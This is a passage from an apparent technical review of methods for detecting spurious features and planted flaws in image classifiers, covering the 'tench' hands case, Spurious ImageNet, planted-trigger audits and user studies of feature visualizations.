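The extended survey also replaced the noise with a comparison of unaltered photographs. If $S_c$ is the set of spurious units for class $c$, the spuriosity of a picture is

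$$\frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{j\in S_c}\frac{\bar a_j(x)-\mu_{cj}}{d_{cj}}$$

where $\mu_{cj}$ and $d_{cj}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's activation over the pictures of the class. An otter in rippling water gets a high value and an otter on land a low one. The researchers ranked each class's validation pictures this way and compared a network's accuracy on the ten highest with its accuracy on the ten lowest.

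All 89 networks tested did worse, on average, when the usual surroundings were missing. The size of the gap varied between classes similarly across networks, and the researchers conclude that the training data influence this bias far more than the training method does. The tench studies, which covered only a handful of networks, suggested the same.

With ten pictures in each group, one error shifts a class's gap by 10 percentage points, so the average gap over 357 classes is much more reliable than the gap for any one class. The groups may also differ in other ways; for instance, an otter on land might be further from the camera.

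In some classes the gap was negative, meaning that the network did worse when the spurious feature was prominent. The researchers attribute this to features that are even more strongly associated with another class. For example, hands could make the network do worse on one kind of fish if they appear more often with another kind. Many of the pictures that contributed to the negative gaps also had wrong labels or showed several objects.

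### Combining units into components

Ranking units one at a time can miss a feature that several of them share. If ten units each respond a little to hands, all ten may rank below fifth even though their combined effect is large. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore looked for combinations of units using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most.

They began with the contributions to the class score. Let $u_j(x)=w_{cj}\,\bar a_j(x)$ be what unit $j$ adds to the score of class $c$ for picture $x$, and let $\mu_j$ now be the average of $u_j$ over the training pictures of the class. The score is then

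$$s_c(x)=b_c+\sum_j\mu_j+\sum_j\big(u_j(x)-\mu_j\big)$$

The first two terms are the same for every picture, and only the last sum varies. Principal component analysis finds a direction $v_1$ along which the list of differences $u(x)-\mu$ varies most within the class, then a direction $v_2$ at right angles to it that accounts for as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on. Each direction has length 1. Any list of differences is a sum of steps along these directions:

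$$u(x)-\mu=\sum_l t_l(x)\,v_l,\qquad t_l(x)=\big(u(x)-\mu\big)\cdot v_l$$

Adding up the entries on both sides gives the contribution of each component to the score:

$$\alpha_l(x)=t_l(x)\sum_j v_{lj},\qquad s_c(x)=b_c+\sum_j\mu_j+\sum_l\alpha_l(x)$$

The split is exact. The analysis can return either a direction or its opposite, but this doesn't matter because reversing $v_l$ changes the sign of both factors in $\alpha_l$ and leaves their product unchanged.

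An invented example shows how this differs from ranking single units. Two units respond to hands and one responds to scales. Half of the pictures show a fish in somebody's hands, and the constant $b_c$ is zero.

| Contribution to the "tench" score | Hand unit 1 | Hand unit 2 | Scales unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish in a hand | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Fish without a hand | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 8 |

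In a ranking by average contribution, the scales unit comes first, and a few fin units with averages of 2 would push the hand units further down the list. The scales unit's contribution never varies, so the first component includes only the two hand units, with $v_1=(0.71,\,0.71,\,0)$. For a fish in a hand, $t_1$ is about 2.12, and multiplying it by the sum of the entries of $v_1$, 1.41, gives $\alpha_1=3$. Without a hand, $\alpha_1$ is −3. Adding $\alpha_1$ to the average score of 8 gives 11 with a hand and 5 without, so this component alone accounts for the whole effect of the hand.

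Conversely, the method misses features that contribute the same amount to every picture. If every training picture showed a hand and the hand units contributed 3 each time, their contribution would not vary, so no component would represent hands. The ranking by average contribution would be more likely to find them.

### Two judges

Neuhaus and colleagues used feature visualization to make pictures from which people could judge each component. They started from a plain grey image and changed it by a limited amount over 200 steps to raise $\alpha_l$. They did this for the 128 components of each class with the most variation, then kept the ten whose pictures received the highest probability for the class. The method again required a robust model. Synthetic pictures were central to this survey, unlike the earlier one. If a bird feeder appears on the grey background without a bird, that is a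 strong sign that the feeder alone raises the score for "hummingbird".

A machine-learning researcher looked at the ten components of every class, each with its synthetic picture, the five training pictures with the highest $\alpha_l$, and heat maps. The researcher marked a component as spurious only if the synthetic picture mainly showed something other than the object, the same thing appeared in all five training pictures, and the heat maps lay mostly off the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all, and yielded 337 components. A second judge checked these and removed any on which the two disagreed, leaving 322 components in 233 classes.

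The second judge could therefore correct false alarms but not omissions. This rule tends to produce a short, reliable list, while the earlier survey accepted a unit if only three of five workers agreed. Neuhaus and colleagues illustrate how close those votes could be with the class "groom", where four of the five units from the earlier survey highlighted nearly the same thing in nearly the same pictures. The workers had voted three of the four spurious and one core, and three of the four votes were three to two.

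### Photographs of the cue without the object

To test whether a spurious feature alone is enough to produce the label, Neuhaus and colleagues searched OpenImages, a collection of nine million photographs, for pictures that contain the feature but not the object. Such pictures were easy to find for some classes. For example, they collected 179 photographs, most likely of graffiti, that contain no freight car but were labelled "freight car" by the robust model and three ordinary networks.

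The test set, Spurious ImageNet, contains 75 photographs for each of 100 classes, with one spurious feature per class. For each photograph, both judges had to agree that it showed the feature and not the object, and at least two of the four networks had to give it the class label anyway.

The test set can't be used to estimate how often a feature triggers a label, because the second condition limits it to photographs that had already misled two networks. Neuhaus and colleagues instead measured how well a network separates these photographs from real examples of the class. Their score, the AUC, is the chance that the network gives the class a higher probability for a randomly chosen validation picture of the class than for a randomly chosen photograph of the feature alone. A network that ignores the feature should score close to 1, and one that can't tell the two groups apart scores 0.5.

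Averaged over the 100 classes, the robust ResNet-50 scored 0.63 and a standard one 0.85. Training first on the larger version of ImageNet improved the score of a large ConvNeXt from 0.80 to 0.91 and that of a vision transformer from 0.85 to 0.92. The researchers suggest that this works best when the larger version has a separate class for the feature, as it does for flags, so that the network learns to tell a flag from a flagpole.

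A network can score high on a class and still make many errors. The larger ConvNeXt scored 0.93 for "quill", but it applied that label to more than 70 percent of the photographs of handwriting, with slightly less confidence than for real quills. One network labelled every photograph of ice hockey players without a visible puck as "puck". Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that it had never learned the object, because a puck is usually too small to see in the training photographs.

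A smaller trial does give actual rates. The researchers collected ten photographs each of hummingbird feeders, buildings on canals and American flags, without consulting any network. The robust ResNet-50 labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the canal scenes "gondola" and seven of the flags "flagpole". The researchers then changed the network so that the spurious components could no longer raise the score:

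$$s_c'(x)=s_c(x)-\sum_{l\in S_c}\max\{\alpha_l(x),\,0\}$$

where $S_c$ is now the set of spurious components. The numbers fell to three, four and zero. This is an ablation of components instead of units, and it links the judges' labels to the network's errors more directly than the photographs alone. It cost little elsewhere, since accuracy on ordinary validation pictures fell from 57.4 to 56.8 percent. On Spurious ImageNet, the average AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.76. When the researchers transferred the change to ordinary networks, the gains were much smaller, typically about 0.01, so the components probably match what those networks use only in part.

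### Why one survey missed the people with the tench

The tench is one of the 100 classes in the Spurious ImageNet test set, and its spurious feature is humans. The test set also includes the sturgeon (humans), the barracouta (humans and hands), and the gar (humans in white shirts). These four are among the five fish that appeared with people most often in the audit of ImageNet's animals. The fifth, the coho salmon, is not in the test set.

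Neuhaus and colleagues list 46 of their 100 classes for which the earlier survey had found no spurious feature, including the tench and the gar. They credit that survey with 630 features in 357 classes, the figures for the full extension, so the tench was not missing simply because it lay outside the first 232 classes. The workers reviewed five of the tench's units and judged all five to be part of the fish.

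One possible reason is that the people in the tench photographs activate many units a little, so that none of these units reaches the top five. Results for another class, "king snake", lend this some support. Neuhaus and colleagues applied their method to the robust model from the earlier survey and found that all five of its top units for "king snake" responded to almost the same feature, which the workers had labelled core, but the fourth principal component of the same network showed hands.

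The question put to the workers may also explain the disagreement. Fingers holding a tench touch its flank, and a 7 × 7 heat map enlarged to the size of the picture can't separate the two cleanly. A worker who sees red over both would reasonably answer that the red lies on the main object. The altered copies might have resolved such cases, but the workers rarely mentioned them. The two surveys also used different robust models and looked at different numbers of candidates (five units in one and ten components in the other), so no single cause has been established.

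The other evidence on the tench favours Neuhaus and colleagues, but their result isn't independent of it. They belong to the Tübingen group whose earlier study found fingers and faces in altered tench photographs, and they took their robust ResNet-50 from that study. A judge in this group would have known about the fingers and faces before seeing the tench's components.

The photographs are stronger evidence than the judgement because they involve ordinary networks and real pictures. At least two of four networks labelled each of 75 photographs "tench" although two people agreed that it showed humans and no tench, so something other than a tench was enough to produce the label. The selected photographs don't show how common such errors are. They might occur in half of all photographs of anglers, or in a tiny share of the nine million pictures the researchers searched.

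The photographs also don't necessarily show that people alone are enough. A picture of an angler holding a carp would meet both conditions, and the network might have relied on the carp as much as on the angler. Spurious ImageNet allows such pictures, since it includes photographs of bees on a hummingbird feeder, and "bee" is itself an ImageNet class. Telling a tench from a similar fish also requires a specialist.

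A network also correctly labelled most of the 80 new photographs of tench in nets and under water. Together, these results suggest that the tench is a milder case than the puck. The network has learned to recognize the fish without people, but it can also give the label to photographs of people, with or without another fish.

### Painting the object out

A more uniform test takes ordinary validation pictures and removes the object from all of them. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) did this with software in *Corner Cases*, using the box that ImageNet supplies around the object in every validation picture. One program traced the object's outline inside the box, and another filled the hole with a plausible continuation of the background. The researchers then measured how often a ConvNeXt still gave the original label.

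They use the resulting accuracy to measure how much each class depends on the background. The classes with the highest accuracy include "snorkel", "bobsled", "volleyball", "basketball", "canoe" and "geyser". Those with the lowest include several breeds of dog and the box turtle. Classes in which the object is small and far from the centre tended to depend more on the background, but the correlation was weak.

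This survey changes the input for every class and needs no judges, so it avoids the disagreements over heat maps. But it can't identify which cue the network uses. A basketball picture without the ball still shows players, a hoop and a court, and the network may be using any of them. Painting over the object may also leave traces of its outline.

In a second experiment, Fatima and colleagues pasted the object back, at different sizes, onto its own painted-out background or onto one from another class. A ResNet-50 that labelled 76.1 percent of normal pictures correctly gave these results when the object was in the centre:

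| Size of the pasted object | Own background | Background from another class |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter of the picture | 65.9% | 46.6% |
| One sixteenth of the picture | 38.6% | 8.7% |

The background matters much more when the object is small. Part of the loss of accuracy occurs because the new background may contain cues for its own class, which compete with the object's. In one example, a tench appears on a background from a zucchini picture. The ConvNeXt recognized the fish when it was in the centre but labelled the image "zucchini" when it was further out.

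For the tench, though, this experiment can't separate the fish from the hand, because the researchers pasted everything inside the box and counted it all as core. A box around a held fish nearly always includes the fingers.

### When the cue is a group of people

The same kind of survey can reveal unfair bias. *Spuriosity Rankings* also applied its method to classifying hair as blond or brown in Celeb-A, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. The researchers kept the robust model's units unchanged and trained only a new final layer. Some of the most important units responded to the face instead of the hair. For such a unit, the people in the most activating pictures appeared to be of one race, and those in the least activating pictures appeared to be of another. The researchers warn that a classifier could associate brown skin with the label "brown hair" and so fail on brown-skinned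 people with blond hair. They predicted these errors from inspecting units and pictures, and did not measure them by changing skin colour in photographs. This partly addresses Singla and Feizi's earlier warning that heat maps might miss race. A heat map on a face doesn't reveal which property of the face matters, but comparing the pictures that activate a unit most with those that activate it least can.

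### Letting software name the units

The 13 hours of labelling covered ten components per class in a single network, and each additional network would need the same amount of labelling. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, replaced the judges with CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns each picture or phrase into a list of numbers, and the lists for a picture and a phrase are similar when the two fit together.

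SemanticLens first collects the real pictures that activate a unit most, usually 30 on ImageNet. It crops each picture to the part relevant to the unit, using the backward calculation of relevance that Achtibat and colleagues developed. CLIP converts the crops to vectors, whose average, $\vartheta_j$, represents the unit. Dreyer and colleagues decided against synthetic pictures because these often look unlike anything in the training data.

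An auditor then writes two lists for a class, one of valid concepts and one of spurious concepts. For "tench", the valid list might contain "fin" and "fish scales", and the spurious list "hand" and "river bank". CLIP converts these phrases to vectors as well. The unit's match with each list is its similarity to the closest entry:

$$a_j^{\text{valid}}=\max_{v\,\in\,\text{valid}}\cos(\vartheta_j,v),\qquad a_j^{\text{spur}}=\max_{v\,\in\,\text{spurious}}\cos(\vartheta_j,v)$$

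A unit that matches neither list counts as unexpected. If the auditor had forgotten to list nets, for example, a unit for nets would still be flagged for a closer look. Concept vectors lack this advantage because they can only test concepts that somebody has thought of. Relevance scores indicate which units contributed to a given prediction.

The label depends on which real photographs activate the unit, and no step changes those photographs, so it has the same weakness as any set of dataset examples. Crops that show fingers on a fish's flank would match "hand" and "fish scales" about equally well, whichever the unit responds to. CLIP learned from captioned photographs and may itself associate anglers with fish. The relevance score connects the class to whatever the unit detects, which may differ from the name CLIP gave it.

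### Concept circuits in vision transformers

Nobody switched off the units in Summit's graphs to see whether they mattered. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, September 2026) presents a method that produces a similar graph for vision transformers and includes that test. Chen, Li and Peng trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of the computation in every layer of a transformer. The transcoder uses a dictionary of 6,144 features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature is meant to respond to one recognizable thing, which a single unit often doesn't do.

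The transcoder's weights also contain the connections between features in different layers. If $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight from an earlier feature $s$ to a later feature $t$, the graph uses

$$\hat w_{s\to t}=P(a_s>0\text{ and }a_t>0)\;w_{s\to t}$$

where $P$ is the share of cases in which both features are active. This correction removes connections that exist on paper but rarely come into play. In an invented case, a connection with a weight of 2 between features that are active together 1 percent of the time gets a value of 0.02, and one with a weight of 0.5 and a share of 20 percent gets 0.1. To draw the graph for a class, the researchers start from the last-layer features that its pictures activate most and trace the strongest connections backwards.

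They tested the graphs on 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes in three transformers: CLIP's image network, a network trained without labels (DINO), and one trained on labelled images in the usual way. For each class, they replaced the ten most important earlier features with their average values and measured the accuracy again.

| Network | Unchanged | Ten random features replaced | Ten most important features replaced |
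|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60% | 66% | 22% |
| DINO | 76% | 73% | 62% |
| Supervised transformer | 70% | 66% | 44% |

Removing random features raised CLIP's accuracy by 6 points, so differences of a few points mean little here. Removing the most important features caused far larger losses in CLIP and the supervised transformer, and a smaller but still clear loss in DINO. When Chen and colleagues chose the ten features by the uncorrected weights instead, CLIP's accuracy fell only to 48 percent, which supports the correction.

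They also use the graphs to search for shortcuts automatically, by comparing the strength of each connection with how often its two features are active together. On Waterbirds, a dataset with a planted shortcut, they report an 11 percent improvement over earlier methods for removing shortcuts.

The test on 50 classes changes the inside of the network but not the photographs. It shows that the features in the graph affect the label, which Summit's graph could not show, but it does not distinguish relevant features, such as a fin, from spurious ones, such as a hand. To find out which features are spurious, someone still has to look at the pictures that activate them and name each feature.

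## Experiments in which the flaw was planted

The two large surveys of ImageNet disagreed about the tench, and nobody can score them properly because nobody has a complete list of the spurious features that a real network uses. An auditor can check the features that a method reports but can't count the ones it missed. Some researchers have therefore trained networks with a flaw they chose, then tested whether a method or a person finds it.

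A fair test needs sound networks as well as flawed ones, because a method that reports a flaw every time never misses one. The two error rates are

$$\text{misses}=P(\text{no report}\mid\text{flaw}),\qquad \text{false alarms}=P(\text{report}\mid\text{no flaw})$$

In a pilot study for *Two4Two* (2021), a set of computer-drawn pictures, thirty people judged what a classifier relied on, with the help of a simple explanation based on examples. The training pictures contained two planted biases. Only 43 percent of participants noticed the colour bias, and 47 percent noticed the rotation bias. For two patterns that the classifier ignored, 90 and 83 percent correctly said that it did not rely on them.

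### A hospital tag, stripes and a blur

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and tell ten dog breeds apart. They planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

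To confirm that a network had learned to rely on the signal, they took pictures that it did not assign to the affected class $c$, added the signal, and counted how many labels changed to $c$:

$$P\big(\hat y(x+\text{signal})=c\;\big|\;\hat y(x)\neq c\big)$$

In this test of sufficiency, a network counted as flawed if its value was above 0.85. A sound network had to stay below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

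The researchers examined three types of explanation: heat maps of the pixels that influence a score, concept vectors, and lists of the training pictures that most influenced a prediction. They did not examine feature visualization, so the results apply to Summit only indirectly.

They compared each heat map with an ideal one that marks only the planted signal, on a scale where 1 means identical and values above 0.75 mean high similarity. These are the results for the tag in the dog pictures:

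| Heat-map method | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag, but almost as strongly when the network ignored it. In this task, a heat map centred on the tag was hardly evidence that the network relied on it. The difference was larger for the hand X-rays, where heat maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for flawed networks and 0.46 to 0.61 for sound ones. For the blur, the heat maps of flawed networks scored only 0.13 to 0.35 across the three tasks.

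Concept vectors gave fewer false alarms. They detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and only when someone had made a vector for the signal. When the researchers tested only ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, they found no significant difference between flawed and sound networks. A method that finds concepts automatically by cutting pictures into segments isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and failed for the stripes and the blur.

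Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such explanations can confirm that a network relies on a visible signal if the auditor already suspects it. The auditor then knows to choose a picture that contains the tag and to ask about the class that goes with it. An auditor without that suspicion has no reason to choose that picture or class, and may look only at pictures without a tag, where the explanations gave no clear warning.

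### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

The same researchers gave the explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some knew that the classifier might rely on a spurious signal, and the others did not. The table gives the median ratings:

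| Explanation | Flawed, not warned | Flawed, warned | Sound, not warned | Sound, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept vectors | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

None of the explanations led participants who had not been warned to clearly reject the flawed classifier, although their median rating was one point lower with an explanation than without one. Among participants who had been warned, only those shown concept vectors rejected it. Participants shown lists of influential pictures gave flawed and sound classifiers the same median rating of 3, so the lists seem to have reduced trust in general. The ratings are an indirect measure of whether participants noticed the signal, since a person can give a 3 without noticing it.

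### Information that people overlook

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied directly in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, arguing that explanations contain more information about unknown flaws than people can see. They also criticized the similarity scores as hard to interpret. In an example they constructed, an ideal heat map scored 1.000 and one of pure noise scored 0.965.

Their alternative replaces the human viewer with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound networks on simple computer-drawn shapes. They trained the classifier to tell whether an explanation came from a flawed or a sound network, and tested it on new networks. When the signal was a small square in the corner, the classifier was right for 80 percent of the heat maps and 89 percent of the lists of influential pictures, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For pictures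 of the affected class that did not contain the square, the rates were 84 and 94 percent.

The flaw therefore left traces even where the signal was absent. But the classifier had been trained on explanations of 140 networks, half of which had the flaw it was meant to detect. An auditor who has a single network and doesn't know what flaw to look for has no such examples.

### Caricatures of altered networks

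Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, did test a form of feature visualization. A caricature is a synthetic picture that produces the same pattern of activation in a layer as a given photograph $x$, only more strongly:

$$x^*=\arg\max_{x'}\;h(x')\cdot h(x)$$

where $h$ is the list of the layer's activations. The researchers made caricatures of 50 photographs for 24 deliberately altered versions of ResNet-50 and for 12 normal ones that differed only in the random seed used in training. A computer measured how different the pictures looked. An altered network counted as detected if its caricatures were more unusual, on average, than those of every normal network.

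The caricatures revealed all ten networks that had undergone drastic changes, such as training on very noisy pictures, and all six that contained a backdoor, a planted pattern that triggers a wrong label. But they revealed only one of four networks trained on pictures with the class number printed in a corner, and none of three trained without pictures of one class. They also failed to reveal a network trained on the version of ImageNet with blurred faces. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that removing a class hardly changes what a network learns to detect, because classes share most of their features.

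These results don't directly give the miss rate for human viewers, because a person might notice a faint digit in a caricature even if it barely affects the computed distance. In other ways the test was easier than a real audit. The normal networks were nearly identical, which made an unusual one stand out, and an auditor often has no normal networks for comparison.

### Forks, stickers and elephant skin

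Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the most extensive test of synthetic pictures on human viewers, in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They trained a ResNet-50 to make twelve false associations, each linking a trigger to an unrelated class. Four triggers were small stickers, such as a smiley face. Four were styles that changed the look of the whole picture, such as the texture of elephant skin. The other four were everyday objects, such as a fork, which made the network more likely to label a picture "cicada".

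The researchers then used nine methods to generate pictures of whatever might trigger each class. For each method, 100 people looked at ten pictures per trigger and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods together.

| Method | Right answers, averaged over the 12 triggers |
|---|---|
| Feature visualization of inner units, frequency version | 12% |
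| Feature visualization of the class score, frequency version | 12% |
| TABOR, a method for finding backdoors | 18% |
| Feature visualization of inner units, smooth version | 24% |
| Adversarial patches | 30% |
| Feature visualization of the class score, smooth version | 37% |
| Natural patches found by copy/paste search | 39% |
| Patches from a retrained generator | 42% |
| Patches from an adjusted generator | 47% |
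| All nine together | 49% |

The frequency version searches over spatial frequencies, as in the method that Summit uses, and its pictures were no more helpful than guessing. The smooth version uses a small network to compute the colour of each pixel, which raised the success rate for the class score to 37 percent. Both versions were used on the same network to look for the same flaws, so viewers can miss a flaw just because of how the picture is built. The result doesn't transfer directly to Summit, which was used on InceptionV1 and showed real patches beside the synthetic pictures.

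Pictures of inner units, the kind that Summit relies on, did no better than pictures of the class score in the frequency version and worse in the smooth version. In the smooth version, 83 percent of people recognized the fork from pictures of the class score, but only 39 percent from pictures of inner units. Casper and colleagues chose the ten units in the second-to-last layer that raised the score for the affected class the most. They suspect that the network usually recognizes a trigger through several units together, and that many of the ten units showed features unrelated to the flaw.

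The type of trigger mattered even more than the method. With all the pictures available, people were right 81 percent of the time for objects, 58 percent for stickers and 8 percent for styles. Part of the difference may come from the questionnaire, which described the objects in words but showed the stickers and styles as pictures. A strong effect on the network did not make a trigger easy to find, since the styles changed the label in 82 to 100 percent of tests and the objects in only 31 to 43 percent.

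Casper and colleagues also tried 16 heat-map methods on pictures that already contained a sticker. Most struggled to mark the sticker more accurately than a simple edge detector.

### Finding the trigger without a list

The survey made the task easier by including the right answer among the options. In a later contest, entrants had to identify four secret triggers, all everyday objects, in the same network without this help. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that two of the five entries named all four objects, two named three, and one named only one. Four of the entries identified the chair, which made the network more likely to answer "coho salmon" when it appeared in a picture.

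Both entries that named all four objects compared the flawed network with a sound one. One of them measured how sensitive each network was to a long list of concepts and picked those to which the flawed network was much more sensitive. This comparison would probably fail for the tench, because any network trained on the usual photographs could have learned the same association with hands. The sound network would have to be trained on tench photographs without people.

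Another entry generated pictures by maximizing the class score and found that strong natural features tended to hide the planted ones. If the hand is instead one of the strongest features of the tench class, it will be easy to see in such a picture but may hide weaker features.

One entry also beat the earlier record on the twelve known triggers, but no method has reliably helped people identify the styles.

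More recently, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, automated the search for suspect features with an agent built from a language model that can generate and edit pictures. The agent proposes a feature, tests it, and checks whether its conclusion predicts the scores of new pictures. If not, it starts another round. It usually finishes within two to four rounds. Its conclusions improved over these rounds on 130 recognition systems with planted dependencies of 18 types. The agent also found that CLIP's image network recognizes teachers by their classrooms, and that YOLOv8, a program that detects objects for self-driving cars, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

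These 130 systems are a limited test of unit inspection. Li and colleagues built each from two programs, one that detects the object and another that lowers the score when a chosen attribute is missing. The dependency is therefore known exactly, but the network did not learn it in training, so no picture of a unit could reveal it.

### Sorting pictures by what the network used

Another approach sorts the pictures into groups according to how the network classified them. Delzer and Bender (April 2026) tested one such method, SpRAy, in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. SpRAy calculates how relevant each pixel or unit is to the label and places pictures with similar patterns of relevance close together on a map. If a network recognizes some horses by their shape and others by a copyright notice, the two sets should form separate groups.

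The researchers used five datasets. They made two versions of each of the first four, with different distributions of a misleading cue. Each version had 1,000 pictures, and the rarest combination of class and cue appeared in ten of them. In the fifth dataset, the misleading cue occurred naturally.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Usable groups found by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is a small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background | Both versions |
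| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of a watermark | One version |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender | Neither version |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain cancer? | Colour typical of a hospital | One version |
| Follicles | How mature is an ovarian follicle? | Size of the follicle | Yes (one version only) |

These flaws were hard to detect from ordinary accuracy. In one version of Squares, the network correctly classified 97.5 percent of validation pictures, which contained the same cue, but only 51 percent of test pictures in which all the combinations were equally common.

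People looking at the maps identified the groups almost perfectly for Squares but made many mistakes elsewhere. In the usable version of CelebA Smiling, they picked out 30 pictures as unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, but only six were. Automatic clustering was much worse. Of four standard algorithms, three never produced usable groups and the fourth did so only occasionally. Delzer and Bender suspect that the algorithms failed because the groups differed so much in size.

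The groups on the map sometimes reflected a cue that nobody had planned. Some tissue pictures had a black bar across them, and all of these happened to show healthy tissue. The faces in CelebA Blond often formed groups by background colour instead of gender. These maps counted as failures because their groups did not match the planned cue. However, the network may well have used the black bar as a shortcut, since it appeared only with healthy tissue. The researchers did not test this, and they had no labels for the bar. In an experiment with a planted flaw, a real discovery can therefore be scored as a mistake.

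The researchers also knew which cue they were looking for when they adjusted the method's many settings. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could get the same results.

The study then compared five ways of correcting the networks. The most consistent one, which had the highest average accuracy across groups in six of the nine versions, does not require groups. In this method, a teacher checks whether each counterfactual image really shows the new class. If it doesn't, the method adds it to the training data under its old label. The teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert. In the tench example, a teacher would reject an image that had been altered to show fingers but no fish. In the version of Squares described above, the method raised accuracy on the balanced test from 51 to 94.5 percent.

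### Why the tench is an easy case

A hand holding a tench is easier to find than most of these planted flaws. It is visible, has an everyday name and occupies one part of the picture. Anyone can also look through the training photographs.

Hohman and colleagues still deserve credit for finding the flaw without already suspecting it. Most participants in these experiments could not do that even with simpler flaws, and most later researchers only had to confirm the suspicion. A single discovery also can't establish a miss rate, because nobody knows how many spurious features the graphs for the other 999 classes did not show.

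Viewers could easily have missed other flaws in the same photographs. If anglers' pictures had a slightly warmer colour or a softer background than pictures of other fish, the results for blurs and styles suggest that most viewers would overlook the difference, and no unit's picture would have an obvious name. The network might also rely on how large the fish appears, since anglers hold their catch close to the camera. Heat maps would then highlight the fish and look sensible, even though size in the picture, like the angler's hand, is not a feature of the tench itself.

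A gap in the training data is even harder to see in pictures of units. If removing a whole class from ImageNet left the caricatures almost unchanged, a shortage of photographs of tench under water would probably leave no visible trace. Plumb and colleagues found the network's weakness on such photographs by looking at its confidence in individual images.

A method that finds planted flaws may not find natural ones. Casper and colleagues note that planting tends to create an unusually strong association, which may be easier to find than an ordinary bug. Researchers also plant flaws they can imagine and describe, usually one at a time. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) observes that earlier user studies had mostly tested heat maps on datasets with a single, simple bias, whereas the tench photographs contain several cues that occur together.

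A natural flaw can also be easier to find than a planted one. An auditor of the cicada network had to rely on synthetic pictures because ordinary photographs of cicadas give no hint of a fork. Ordinary photographs of tench often show hands, which an auditor could notice without synthetic pictures. The 49 percent success rate for planted triggers is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on how often people would find a natural flaw like the one in the tench class.

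## Whether a visualization shows what a unit detects

People chose the names in the tench graph, such as "finger" and "hand", by looking at pictures of units and describing what they saw. In the experiments with planted flaws, viewers often misread such pictures, but they had to work out what affected a whole class, and a wrong answer could have many causes. Other researchers have tested how well people understand single units. If a visualization looks like a hand and the unit does detect hands, someone who has seen the visualization should be able to predict which new photographs will activate the unit.

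### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) turned this prediction into a task with a right answer. The study used InceptionV1, the network in which Hohman and colleagues found the tench's hand units. For each unit, a participant saw nine reference pictures that activate it strongly and nine that activate it least. The participant then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and tried to pick the one that activates it strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

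Ten participants were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic reference pictures made by the same method as Summit's. With real photographs, they were right 92 percent of the time and gave their correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average. Without references, their accuracy was close to chance.

A simple model helps to interpret these percentages. Suppose a participant knows the answer in a share $k$ of the trials and guesses in the rest. The share of right answers is then

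$$p=k+\frac{1-k}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=2p-1$$

On this assumption, participants knew the answer in 64 percent of the trials with synthetic references and 84 percent of those with real ones.

Borowski and colleagues included the real photographs only as a baseline and did not expect them to do better. A second experiment confirmed the result: 23 people answered correctly 72 percent of the time with synthetic references and 91 percent of the time with real ones. People with experience of convolutional networks did no better than lay people. Participants scored only slightly higher on units chosen for their clear visualizations than on random ones, and the difference could be due to chance.

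The researchers designed the task to maximize performance, so they chose the two photographs from opposite extremes. The task also can't separate features that occur together. If a unit detects a fish's flank, a participant who thinks it detects fingers will still choose a photograph of an angler over one of a bus. This may explain part of the advantage of real reference photographs, which contain the same combinations of objects as the test photographs. Borowski and colleagues answer a related objection by pointing out that the purpose is to explain how units behave on natural pictures. That standard is fair for predicting activations, but an auditor of the tench class needs to know whether the unit responds to the fingers or the fish.

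### Covering the hand or the fish

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered a 90 × 90 pixel square in each. They placed the square where it lowers the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activates the unit strongly. For a unit that detects hands and a photograph of an angler, this would be the copy in which the hand is still visible. Guessing would be right half the time.

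The experiment used InceptionV1 and involved 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers. Each worker saw one kind of reference picture, or none. The researchers also calculated how often two simple rules would give the right answer without any references.

| References or rule | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No references | 60% |
| Synthetic pictures | 67% |
| Real photographs, alone, blurred or mixed with synthetic pictures | 66–67% |
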